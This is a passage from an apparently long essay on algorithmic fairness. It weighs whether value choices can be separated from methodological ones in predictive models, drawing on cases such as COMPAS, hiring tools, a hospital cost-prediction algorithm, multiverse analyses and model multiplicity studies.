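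Douglas has proposed a test based on the role that values play. They may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not serve directly as grounds for accepting or rejecting a claim. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson similarly allows values that do not drive an inquiry to a predetermined conclusion. Douglas's test deals well with wishful thinking, because it permits the modeller to reason "wrongly calling these people defaulters would do serious harm, so I need more proof" but not "I want group B to look creditworthy". But both lines of reasoning produce the same 0.3, and an auditor cannot see which one was behind it. The auditor could check whether the modeller treated group A's incomplete files in the same way, but even a difference would not be conclusive, because a wrong refusal might really harm people in B more.

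An auditor can check a process more easily. Some process tests require modellers to follow standards that other people can expect them to follow, while others look at the whole social arrangement in which the work takes place. Johnson proposes ethical review boards for machine learning, like those that oversee research on human subjects. A process test responds to the democratic worry about value-laden science because it prevents one modeller from making the choice alone. But a bank could follow its procedures perfectly and still publish a rule that counts group B's incomplete files as defaults and group A's as repayments. To object to that rule, people need a standard for judging its content.

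*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* suggests judging the tests by whether they lead to systems that are adequate for their purpose. An adequate system must represent its subject accurately and suit its users, methods and social background. This standard rules out any test based only on performance metrics. It also requires developers to state a system's purpose, which many would otherwise leave vague. However, it can't be used to judge the purpose itself. A model could be entirely adequate for keeping group B from borrowing, and the reason to reject it would be that nobody should have that purpose.

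## The view that the real dispute is about institutions and power

Some critics think that sorting a model's choices into normative and methodological ones starts too late, because the people who do it work for an institution that has already made the most important choices. A bank usually decides what its lending is for long before anyone fits a model. The law sets a court's purposes, what it may do to defendants, and how they can appeal. The people sorting the model's choices may therefore end up looking for the fairest way to do something the institution should not do at all.

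Arvind Narayanan sets out this criticism at length in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026). Narayanan is a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and calls the work on it an "exercise in disillusionment". He argues that a model's statistical properties have at best a loose relation to what happens to people, so calling a model fair is a category error, the mistake of giving something a property that things of its kind can't have. He argues that fairness belongs to an "algorithmic bureaucracy", meaning the organisation that makes the decisions, with its staff, rules and software.

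### COMPAS without a racial disparity

Narayanan asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it. He doesn't answer, but lists reasons why someone might say no. A court that detains people before trial because of their predicted risk is locking them up for crimes they have not committed, which arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Detention also harms families and neighbourhoods, and a risk tool may delay deeper reform of the courts.

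Equal error rates would not answer any of these objections. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton 2020) gives a starker example, in which a judge refuses parole to everyone regardless of the facts of their cases. Release rates and error rates match across groups because no one is released. The prisoners still have a complaint, which philosophers call non-comparative because it depends on what each prisoner was owed, not on how anyone else fared.

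Bothmann and colleagues could object to this judge too, because they ask society to decide how treatment should vary with task-specific equality, and society would presumably reject a rule that ignores such equality. Pretrial detention is harder for them because once someone has defined *w* as the probability of reoffending, the formula already assumes that a court may detain people for what they might do.

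### Audits that never ask whether the tool works

Companies that sell software for screening job applicants often advertise that it has passed a bias audit. As far as Narayanan knows, none has allowed an independent audit of validity, that is, of whether the scores predict anything about job performance. Some of these tools assess personality from recorded answers to preset questions. Others have applicants play a game in which they choose how long to wait before popping a virtual balloon. When journalists at a Bavarian broadcaster tested a video tool called Retorio, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant.

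A useless tool can do well in a bias audit. Suppose the lender in the loan example tossed a coin for each applicant. In each group, it would approve half of all applicants, half of the good borrowers and half of the bad ones. Three of the four metrics would match exactly between the groups. Only predictive parity would fail, since 65% of approved borrowers in A would repay, compared with 35% in B.

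This is a serious criticism of audits, but a less serious one of the view that society should set the values and experts should then do the estimation. Bothmann and colleagues make accuracy a condition of fairness, so they would call the coin toss unfair.

Narayanan also thinks hiring tools demean applicants, who have to perform for a machine and guess which behaviour it rewards. He considers this a harm even if every group suffers it equally. Employers mostly use such tools to fill shop and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. An auditor who compares applicants within one system will miss this difference between jobs, because applicants for better-paid jobs never enter the system.

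Narayanan hypothesizes that employers buy unproven hiring software because they don't know how to hire well, and because it saves money and gives them legal cover. On this view, the software is a bandage over a broken hiring process, and work on its fairness is "a bandage for a bandage". He admits that it is hard to test whether such work delays reform or merely achieves little.

### Values through the back door

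Narayanan gives several reasons why fairness became the main worry about these systems. It gave computer scientists a clean mathematical problem and lawyers new puzzles, and journalists could count on readers to recognise discrimination as wrong. It also offered what he calls "a back door for values". Redistribution divides Americans, and arguments about it rarely get anywhere. If a gap between groups is a technical defect, experts can fix it without that argument.

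Narayanan calls this depoliticisation a mirage, because somebody still has to decide how strong the correction should be. In 2016, Amazon chose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, and said that it had considered only cost and efficiency. An investigation found that the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood got the service was less than half the share of white residents. Researchers can write a fairness definition to support almost any answer to how much of the country's racial inequality a retailer should repair. Narayanan thinks that question belongs to democratic politics, in which he includes public argument as well as elections.

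He also warns that the public will fiercely resist a fairness criterion it dislikes, however well philosophers defend it. That may be true, but it is a point about strategy. Anti-discrimination law exists partly to protect people whom a majority would be content to treat badly, so the unpopularity of a correction doesn't show that it is unjust.

Values can enter this way without any fairness metric. Narayanan says that the move to algorithms for allocating donated organs has favoured utilitarian aims, such as saving as many lives as possible, over other considerations, such as whether some patients deserve an organ more. He calls this a massive shift in medical ethics, which seems to have happened with little public awareness or debate.

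### What the model's boundary leaves out

Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, a practice they call abstraction. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness researchers define the system too narrowly, including the model but not the people who use it.

Suppose a risk tool recommends release for 70 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, and its maker guarantees that these rates are equal. Judges reject one in ten of the recommendations in the first group and three in ten in the second, so they release 63 people from the first group and 49 from the second. The guarantee covers only the tool's recommendations, and judges decide who is released.

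Narayanan cites an example from Kentucky, where the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that introducing risk assessment benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Within any one county, both groups saw similar increases in release. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, which an auditor could not have predicted from the scores alone.

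Selbst and colleagues describe other mistakes that come from the same habit. A developer may move a tool to a court or an industry where its assumptions are false. A formula can also miss legally important distinctions. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is identical. A tool can also change the institution that adopts it. Criminal law recognises at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence. A dangerousness score is mainly relevant to one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets, and judges who see it every day may come to give that purpose more weight.

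### Ideal and non-ideal theory

The political philosopher John Rawls divided the theory of justice into two parts. Ideal theory works out the principles of a just society, assuming that conditions are favourable and people comply with what justice demands. Non-ideal theory deals with what to do when conditions are bad and many people don't comply. Rawls thought ideal theory came first, because it gives reformers something to aim at.

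Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most work on fairness metrics is small-scale ideal theory. A researcher picks a feature of a fair world, such as equal approval rates, measures how far a model departs from it, and adjusts the model to close the gap. The FiND world, which Bothmann and colleagues proposed two years later, fits this description even better because it is a whole ideal world rather than one feature of such a world.

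One problem with this method is that the size of a gap does not show its cause. Fazelpour and Lipton compare two gaps in US higher education, one between white and East Asian students and the other between white and Black students. Both violate equal representation, but the first appears to favour Asian students despite a history of discrimination against them, while the second is a product of discrimination. A metric that treats all groups symmetrically can't distinguish the two cases.

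*Evidence Without Injustice (2025)* argues that if two societies use the same model, with the same gap in errors between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, the gap should trouble people more in the society where the disadvantaged group suffers more structural injustice. If that is right, nobody can work out how bad a disparity is from the predictions, outcomes and group labels alone.

Closing a gap can also hurt the people it was meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment on admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science, using a method that had to admit men and women at equal rates without considering gender. The method favoured applicants whose applications resembled those of women, such as people interested in human-computer interaction, a subfield that many women already choose. It marked down applicants to male-dominated subfields such as machine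 learning, which disadvantaged the women who applied to the subfields where the programme most needed them.

The third difficulty is assigning responsibility. If schools discriminate and an employer then sees the results in applicants' qualifications, a target that describes a world where everyone behaves well does not determine what the employer owes. In the loan example, closing the gap in approval rates cost the lender 300, and nothing in the metric showed why the lender should pay rather than the state or the employers who had underpaid group B.

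Non-ideal theorists start with a particular complaint, look for its causes, and ask who is able and obliged to do something about them. They still use ideals, but treat them as hypotheses about what would help and revise them if the results are bad. Fazelpour and Lipton take this approach to the impossibility theorems, which show that one decision-maker who controls only their own predictions can't end every disparity at once, not that fairness is impossible. A lender who took this approach would ask why people in B default more often. If it is because they have no savings to cover a bad month, more flexible repayments might help them more than a lower threshold.

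In *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, Sahlgren (2024) replies that ideal and non-ideal work lie on a continuum and answer different questions. Physicists learn from models of frictionless surfaces, though hardly any such surfaces exist. Some non-ideal approaches, following the economist Amartya Sen, rank the available models without describing a perfect one. Others keep the ideal as a distant target and look for acceptable steps towards it. Sahlgren adds that people who only choose among feasible compromises can lose sight of their goal. This seems right, and Fazelpour and Lipton could accept most of it, since they also regard metrics as useful for finding disparities that need investigation. Their case is strongest against companies that treat a metric as proof of fairness. The hiring platform Pymetrics, for example, described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on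 the basis of a single parity metric.

### Asking first whether to predict

People who want to keep normative and methodological choices apart can reply by making "should anyone predict this at all?" the first normative question, as Skirpan and Gorelick did in 2017. Selbst and colleagues similarly recommend that designers first ask whether a technical solution is appropriate, and compare a pretrial risk tool with alternatives such as a presumption of release for people charged with non-violent crimes.

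Defenders can also say that separation makes it harder to introduce values without the public noticing. If a bank's rule counts a repaid loan in group B as worth 4, a newspaper can print the number and a politician can attack it. Narayanan himself wants this openness, and asks for goals that the public can read for the same reason.

The best example for the defenders comes from Narayanan's own essay. Stevenson and another legal scholar, Sandra Mayson, asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers show how bad people consider one harm relative to the other. If people thought a month in jail was half as bad as a serious assault (an invented figure), detaining someone for a month would be worthwhile only if that person had more than a 50% chance of committing such an assault in that month. Stevenson and Mayson found that even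 short stays in jail are so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people who warrant detention. They kept the values, which came from a survey, separate from the probabilities, which came from statistics, and their conclusion condemns the practice of detaining people based on predicted risk.

Their method won't satisfy everyone who objects to preventive detention. Someone who thinks the state must never jail people for what they might do will reject any threshold and object to putting the two harms on one scale.

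Critics have good grounds to doubt that society can finish its part before the experts begin. In 1959, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that administrators cannot rank their values before they compare policies, because how much they want one thing depends on how much of another they must give up. The loan example supports him, since few people could say whether a repaid loan in B should count for 3 or 5 without knowing that 3 means no extra loans and 5 means 750, most of which will default. Narayanan concludes that deliberation about values may have to happen while the model is being built, with the trade-offs in view. Choosing weights remains distinct from making estimates, since people can revise both in the same meeting and still tell them apart.

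### Who gets to ask the questions

Including a question on a list does not give anyone the power to answer no. Selbst and colleagues note that researchers who choose between definitions of fairness also choose whose problems count. They worry that researchers in their field could become "accidental kingmakers" by listening to groups that already have access to them, while the people a system is used to judge have little say.

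Procurement can also take the choice away from the institution. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied the kind of software that colleges buy to identify students at risk of dropping out. The vendor chooses the inputs, the definition of success and what the model optimises. The college answers for the results but can do little except adjust the scores. McConvey and colleagues tested six such adjustments on a research model under simulated versions of these limits, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. The researchers call the result "fairness theatre", in which the numbers on the college's dashboard converge while struggling students still go unnoticed.

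In two of the six cases, the adjustment favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' implementation had used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues blame the contract for leaving colleges unable to detect or override such a mistake. But the mistake also supports those who want to separate normative choices from methodological ones, because a technical setting determined who counted as disadvantaged, which is a normative question. The study tested only adjustments to a finished model, so it can't show how much better a college would do if it controlled the design, and such a college would still face the impossibility results.

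Appeals are another form of power. Narayanan reports that getting institutions to offer real appeals has been much harder than getting them to fix statistical disparities. Appeals need staff, and institutions often automated to save on staff. In the Netherlands, an automated system helped officials accuse families of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. A falsely accused family needs someone who can review its file and withdraw the accusation, which even a well-documented list of value choices does not provide.

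Some of these wider concerns can be measured. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) studied the recommender system at Kiva, a non-profit that arranges small loans for underserved communities. They found that people's concerns about fairness went well beyond how the system distributes benefits between groups, and they developed a set of metrics to track those concerns. But Kiva's employees would be the ones using the metrics, so the critics' question about who holds power would remain.

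### What evidence could settle

Much of this disagreement is empirical. Researchers could find out whether hiring tools predict job performance, how judges respond to scores, and whether publishing a weight leads anyone to contest it. They could also compare how much people gain from a right of appeal and from equal error rates. Narayanan judges that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm, but his evidence is a selection of cases, some of which count against his claim. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that was biased against women, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Institutions do sometimes abandon a system, as Amsterdam did after piloting a welfare model.

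No study of outcomes will settle whether a court may detain someone for a predicted crime, or whether treating everyone equally badly is unfair or wrong in some other way. The dispute is also partly about what to call "fair", and the two sides disagree less about this than they seem to. Bothmann, Scantamburlo and their colleagues agree with Narayanan that a model can't be unfair by itself. They apply the word to the treatment a person receives or to the system that produces it, while Narayanan also applies it to the institution and society around that system. In a review of *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which includes Narayanan's essay, Brendan Shea reports that the companion chapter by the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell also denies that fairness has any "Platonic" definition outside a context.

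A wider analysis covers more of what can go wrong, but the narrower questions still need answers. Selbst and colleagues note that Pennsylvania law requires a risk tool for sentencing. A statistician who believes that nobody should predict reoffending can campaign against the law, but someone still has to choose the cut-off until the law changes.

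## Whether modelling choices change who gets what

A modelling team makes dozens of routine choices, such as which outcome to predict and how to split its data for testing. People who disagree about where values belong also disagree about how changing one of these choices would affect the results.

Bothmann and colleagues should expect modelling choices to have little effect on who gets what. In their account, once society has fixed what *w* means, each person has only one *w* to estimate, so two good estimates should nearly agree, and any difference between them is error. Kleinberg, Rambachan and their colleagues should expect large effects from changing the target or the threshold, but not from swapping one accurate estimator for another. Johnson's claim that values enter at every step would matter most if choices that look technical often moved benefits from one group to another, because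 experts would then be settling value questions whether or not they meant to. Narayanan should expect many changes in scores to affect nobody.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known evidence is about the target variable. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

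The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year, since sicker patients generally cost more. To measure bias, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

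The bias almost disappeared when the researchers compared costs instead of health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, so an auditor who checked its calibration against recorded costs would have passed it. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, perhaps because Black patients had more trouble getting to appointments, trusted doctors less, or got different treatment when they arrived.

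To isolate the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome the model learned to predict | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
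|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so the hospital can't choose among them by comparing accuracy. All three predicted every outcome reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

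The study's better-known estimate is that removing the racial gap in health would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaces healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin are equally healthy. The simulation uses how ill people turned out to be, which no model could know in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target.

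The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost, with the same inputs and training process, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

These figures describe the scores and the list of patients they produce. Enrolment is a further step, and only 1.3% of the sample enrolled. Of the enrolled patients, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%. But enrolment followed the scores only loosely. The enrolled patients accounted for 2.9% of all costs, while the same number of patients with the highest predicted costs would have accounted for 10%. Practice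 site and other administrative rules also affected who got in, so a new target would probably change enrolment by less than the simulation suggests.

Whether changing the target required a value judgement depends on what the hospital wanted. If it wanted to reach the sickest patients, predicting cost was a measurement mistake, and medical records were enough to show it. If it wanted to save money, total cost was still a doubtful target, because these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable cost was a more natural choice. Evidence can settle both points, but not whether the programme should exist to relieve illness or to save money. By choosing the target, the manufacturer had in effect decided that for every hospital that bought the software.

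This case is strong evidence that the target matters, but it does little to show which of the rival views is right, because they all accept that it does. Bothmann and colleagues would say that the manufacturer estimated the wrong *w*. Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped argue that fairness should not change the estimator, also helped expose the bias.

### 61,440 versions of one prediction task

Choices made after the target is fixed are a better test. Researchers can study them with multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable combination of modelling and evaluation choices and compares the results. Psychologists introduced the method in 2016, after many published findings in their field had failed to replicate. Analysts who work independently often reach different results from the same data. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which analysts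 reanalysed each of 100 published social science findings at least five times. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or an opposite effect.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, brought the method to algorithmic fairness. Their task was to predict which Americans have public health insurance, using census survey data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000. They varied nine choices:

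- whether to leave out race, sex, both or neither as inputs;
- which small racial groups to drop from the training data, if any;
- whether to rescale continuous variables;
- how to group ages;
- how to group incomes;
- how to code categories as numbers;
- which of four types of model to use;
- how to split the data into a training set and a test set;
- whether to use a cut-off of 0.5 or one that singles out a tenth or a quarter of the people.

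The options can be combined in 61,440 ways, and Simson and colleagues trained and tested a model for each. They measured fairness by the largest gap between any two racial groups in either true positive rates or false positive rates. A score of 0 means no gap, and 1 is the worst possible.

The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They were only weakly related to performance, with a correlation of 0.19 for accuracy, which suggests that a team could often find a fairer model without losing accuracy. But accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%, so many of these models were not realistic choices. Some did not correctly identify a single insured person. Like the judge who refuses parole to every prisoner, a model that predicts "no insurance" for everyone gets a perfect fairness score.

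Simson and colleagues then used functional analysis of variance to divide the variation in fairness scores among the nine choices and their combinations. The way of splitting the data accounted for 37.5%, the cut-off for 8.1%, and the combination of the two for another 31.3%. No other choice or combination reached 1%. The cut-off that singled out a tenth of the people gave the worst average fairness when the split balanced insured and uninsured people, but the best average under every other way of splitting.

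The split's first-place ranking is surprising, because the split mostly determines who ends up in the test set. A likely explanation is that some groups are very small. The data include nine racial groups, the smallest of which made up about 0.01% of the training data, and the fairness score depends on the largest gap between any two. If a group has two insured people in the test set, its true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Replacing one of them could move the fairness score by half its range, even if the model treated everyone outside the test set as before. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other random seeds and found similar importances. This confirms that the split reliably affects the score, but the importances don't show which way of splitting gives a fairer score, or whether the same one does each time.

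The cut-off affects people, but it is part of the decision rule, and nobody in this debate thinks a modeller should set it alone. Rambachan and colleagues would leave the remaining choices, such as the type of model and the coding of ages, to the modeller. In this study, each of these choices had a small effect on fairness by itself, but together the choices and their combinations accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation.

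The ranking also needs some caution because it measures importance inside a second model, a random forest fitted to predict the fairness score from the choices. Rewolinski and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the 2024 study, show how this can mislead, using a miniature multiverse with three yes-or-no choices. Switching either of the first two always changes the result by 5 percentage points, up or down depending on the other. Switching the third always changes it by 4 points. The method ranked the third choice as the most important because the forest underestimated effects that depend on combinations of choices.

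They propose instead to group the analyses into sets that are identical except for one choice, measure the spread within each set, and average the spreads. If the spread is a variance, two results 0.05 apart give 0.025² = 0.000625, and two results 0.04 apart give 0.02² = 0.0004, which ranks the three choices correctly. The miniature has only eight combinations, so missing a few of them distorts the forest's results a lot. With 61,440 combinations, the distortion is probably much smaller. The split and the cut-off lead by a wide margin, but the order of the minor choices could easily change.

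Simson and colleagues studied one task and say they make no general claim about which choices matter. Nobody received or lost anything because of their predictions.

### One model with 28 fairness scores

In a second experiment, Simson and colleagues changed only how they tested each model. They compared either all nine racial groups with each other or white people with everyone else, and they either kept or excluded the small groups. They also tested on the full data or on one of six parts of it, such as Los Angeles alone or US citizens only. These choices give 28 ways to evaluate the same predictions.

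For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.8%, they were 1.0 apart, so the same model was rated perfectly fair under one evaluation and as unfair as possible under another. Simson and colleagues found that two models that scored 0.64 and 1.00 in the first experiment could both score 0 under a different evaluation.

Combining groups can hide a gap between them. Suppose a lender approves 70% of the white applicants who would repay, 90% of those in a second group and 50% of those in a third. The largest gap between any two groups is 40 percentage points. But if the second and third groups are the same size, the gap between white applicants and everyone else is zero, because 90% and 50% average to 70%.

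A company that wanted a good result could run all 28 evaluations and publish only the best. Simson and colleagues call this fairness hacking, after "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff have used the same term for calculating several metrics and reporting the most flattering one, but with the 28 evaluations a company could keep the same metric throughout. Publishing all the scores would make this harder, although some of the 28 are poor tests. Some exclude small groups, for example, which Simson and colleagues strongly discourage. They included that option because they had seen it in published work.

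### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models can predict the same outcome about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Researchers now call it model multiplicity. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes predictive multiplicity, in which the models give the same person different predictions, from fairness multiplicity, in which they meet a fairness criterion to different degrees. Predictive multiplicity can occur without fairness multiplicity. If two models differ only in which good borrower in group B they wrongly reject, their group statistics match, but which of the two borrowers is rejected depends on the model.

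*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports on 1,500 models trained to read medical images, including X-rays, CT scans and blood cell images, and concludes that relying on any one model exposes some patients to arbitrary predictions. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found less disagreement between models than theory allows. They used data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that a prisoner will return after release. They built 78 simple scoring models with similar error rates and similar gaps between groups, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

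Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of these people. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of them, and the disagreements were mostly about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo derived the lowest possible agreement. If 78 models were each wrong about 30% of people, and the mistakes were spread as evenly as possible, two random models would agree about only 57%. The real models agreed far more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people, even though they gave very different weights to the prisoners' characteristics. The researchers suggest that their extra conditions on the models, such as requiring that progress in rehabilitation never raise a score, may have kept their predictions similar. Earlier studies without such conditions, including some on the COMPAS data, often found more disagreement.

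To handle the other 30% of prisoners, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns. The table compares this policy with RisCanvi and with a single new scoring model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct predictions among people who returned to prison and the share among people who did not.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Flagged, of those who did not return | Missed, of those who returned |
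|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Single new model | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score of 78 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Which of these are equally accurate depends on the measure. By plain accuracy, RisCanvi ties with the lowest-score policy, although RisCanvi misses more than four in five of the people who return. By balanced accuracy, the single new model ties with the lowest-score policy, although the new model wrongly flags many more people. To choose within either pair, a prison service has to decide how bad it is to hold back someone who would not have returned, compared with releasing someone who will.

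Singh and Castillo justify using the lowest score by *favor rei*, the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and they accept that this policy makes the public less safe. Kleinberg and colleagues could reply that the threshold, not the score, should reflect this preference for the defendant. Since most of the disputed cases lie near the threshold, raising it for everyone might have much the same effect and would be easier for the public to see.

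Some of the disagreement between models comes from chance rather than from anyone's choices. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) considers how individual predictions can change when a team keeps its procedure fixed but happens to draw a different sample of training data. If a lender refuses a borrower for this reason, the cause is bad luck, not the modeller's values. The borrower could still object that the lender should have checked how stable the prediction was.

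### From different scores to different treatment

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment at a selective US university that tested whether a different score leads to a different decision. The researchers built two models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted. Both used the same method and inputs, but one learned from a single year of past applications and the other from two. They performed almost equally well on earlier applicants, but gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 people who applied in the 2022 cycle.

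For each application, Lee and colleagues picked one of the two models at random and showed its score to the admissions officers, who didn't know which model it came from. This let them test the effect of a higher score without giving anyone a score from a model known to be worse. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. They conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw.

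That is a fair summary of the average, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so the experiment can't rule out that a higher score improved an applicant's chances by a quarter. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the scores to accept or reject anyone automatically.

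Other institutions respond to scores more strongly. Lee and colleagues cite research in Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, although they were lenient towards young defendants and used the scores less over time. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. Narayanan is therefore right that nobody can tell from the model alone how it will affect people, but the effect is not always small. If a lender approves everyone above a cut-off, changes to the score directly affect which applicants near the cut-off are approved.

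In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a company with ten jobs and 25 qualified applicants. It can fill the jobs in more than 3.2 million ways, all equally good if only qualification matters. A set of equally accurate models may recover only a few of these. The models learn from the same records, and if those records make some qualified people look risky, every model may reject them. In a healthcare case study, Jain and colleagues found that sampling many good models still missed many of the less discriminatory allocations. A team can therefore compare hundreds of models, find that they agree, and wrongly conclude that no better allocation exists.

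### Which choices need a value judgement

A modelling choice can change a fairness score, change how an institution treats people, or be impossible to justify without a value judgement. These are separate findings, but evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

A choice can change the fairness score and nothing else, as in the 28 evaluations of a single model. It can also change both the score and how people are treated without raising any question of value. Suppose the bank with 75 incomplete loan files calls the borrowers and learns that all of them repaid. That lifts group B's low scorers above the threshold, so they now get loans. The effect on group B is large, but people with opposite views about equality should accept the change because it was made only to correct incomplete records.

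A value judgement can also matter when the fairness score stays the same, as with the lender that had three equally profitable ways to equalise approval rates.

A value judgement is necessary when the options affect people differently and neither the evidence nor an agreed aim favours one of them. As Johnson says, choosing a model always requires assumptions beyond the data, but good evidence supports many of those assumptions. The three tests have different results when applied to the cases above.

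| Choice | Changes a fairness score | Changes treatment | Needs a value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting cost or illness | Yes | Yes, if staff act on the scores | Yes, until the hospital has settled its aim |
| The cut-off | Yes | Yes, if it determines the decision | Yes |
| The lowest score of 78 models | Slightly | Yes, if staff act on the scores | Yes |
| Which racial groups to compare | Yes | Only if someone acts on the audit | Yes |
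| How to split the data for testing | Yes | Hardly | No |
| One or two years of admissions data | Slightly | Not detectably | No |
| Telephoning the 75 borrowers | Yes | Yes | No |

The target and the cut-off clearly meet all three conditions, as Kleinberg and colleagues would expect. There is less evidence that every step is a value judgement in a sense that matters to the people affected. Johnson's position is strongest where several models are equally accurate but one of them harms a protected group less. A team that picks a more harmful model can't justify the choice by its accuracy, and convenience is a weak reason. Jain and colleagues note that US discrimination law may oblige lenders, employers and landlords to search for the less harmful model. They don't think using any one of the equally accurate models is arbitrary, since each serves the decision-maker's purpose, but they accept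 that it may still be unfair, for instance if many employers use the same model and it always rejects the same people.

Teams often make such choices without noticing. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) found that researchers in all three of its social science case studies had left some choices to their software's default settings. A lender's team that leaves the cut-off at the usual 0.5 has likewise assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a bad loan costs as much as a good one earns.

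## Whether publics, stakeholders and lawmakers can answer the value questions

A modelling team can leave the value judgements to other people only if those people give answers it can use. Bothmann and colleagues want society to answer three normative questions, and Rambachan and colleagues' planner needs a weight for each group. "The system should be fair" is too vague for either purpose. A lender needs to know which groups to compare, which metric to use and how large a gap to tolerate, or what weight to give a repaid loan in group B, such as 3 rather than 5.

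Researchers have asked members of the public and the staff of one lender questions like these. The US organ transplant network has had to give numerical answers because it ranks patients by points. Lawmakers have mostly given less specific answers.

### Which metrics people choose

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked people without AI training to make fairness decisions that experts usually make. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a prototype tool, examining a credit model trained on 1,000 German loan records. Participants chose the features on which the model should not discriminate, picked a metric for each, and set the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept. The main results cover 26 of the 30 participants, leaving out four who thought about fairness in terms of which inputs the model should use.

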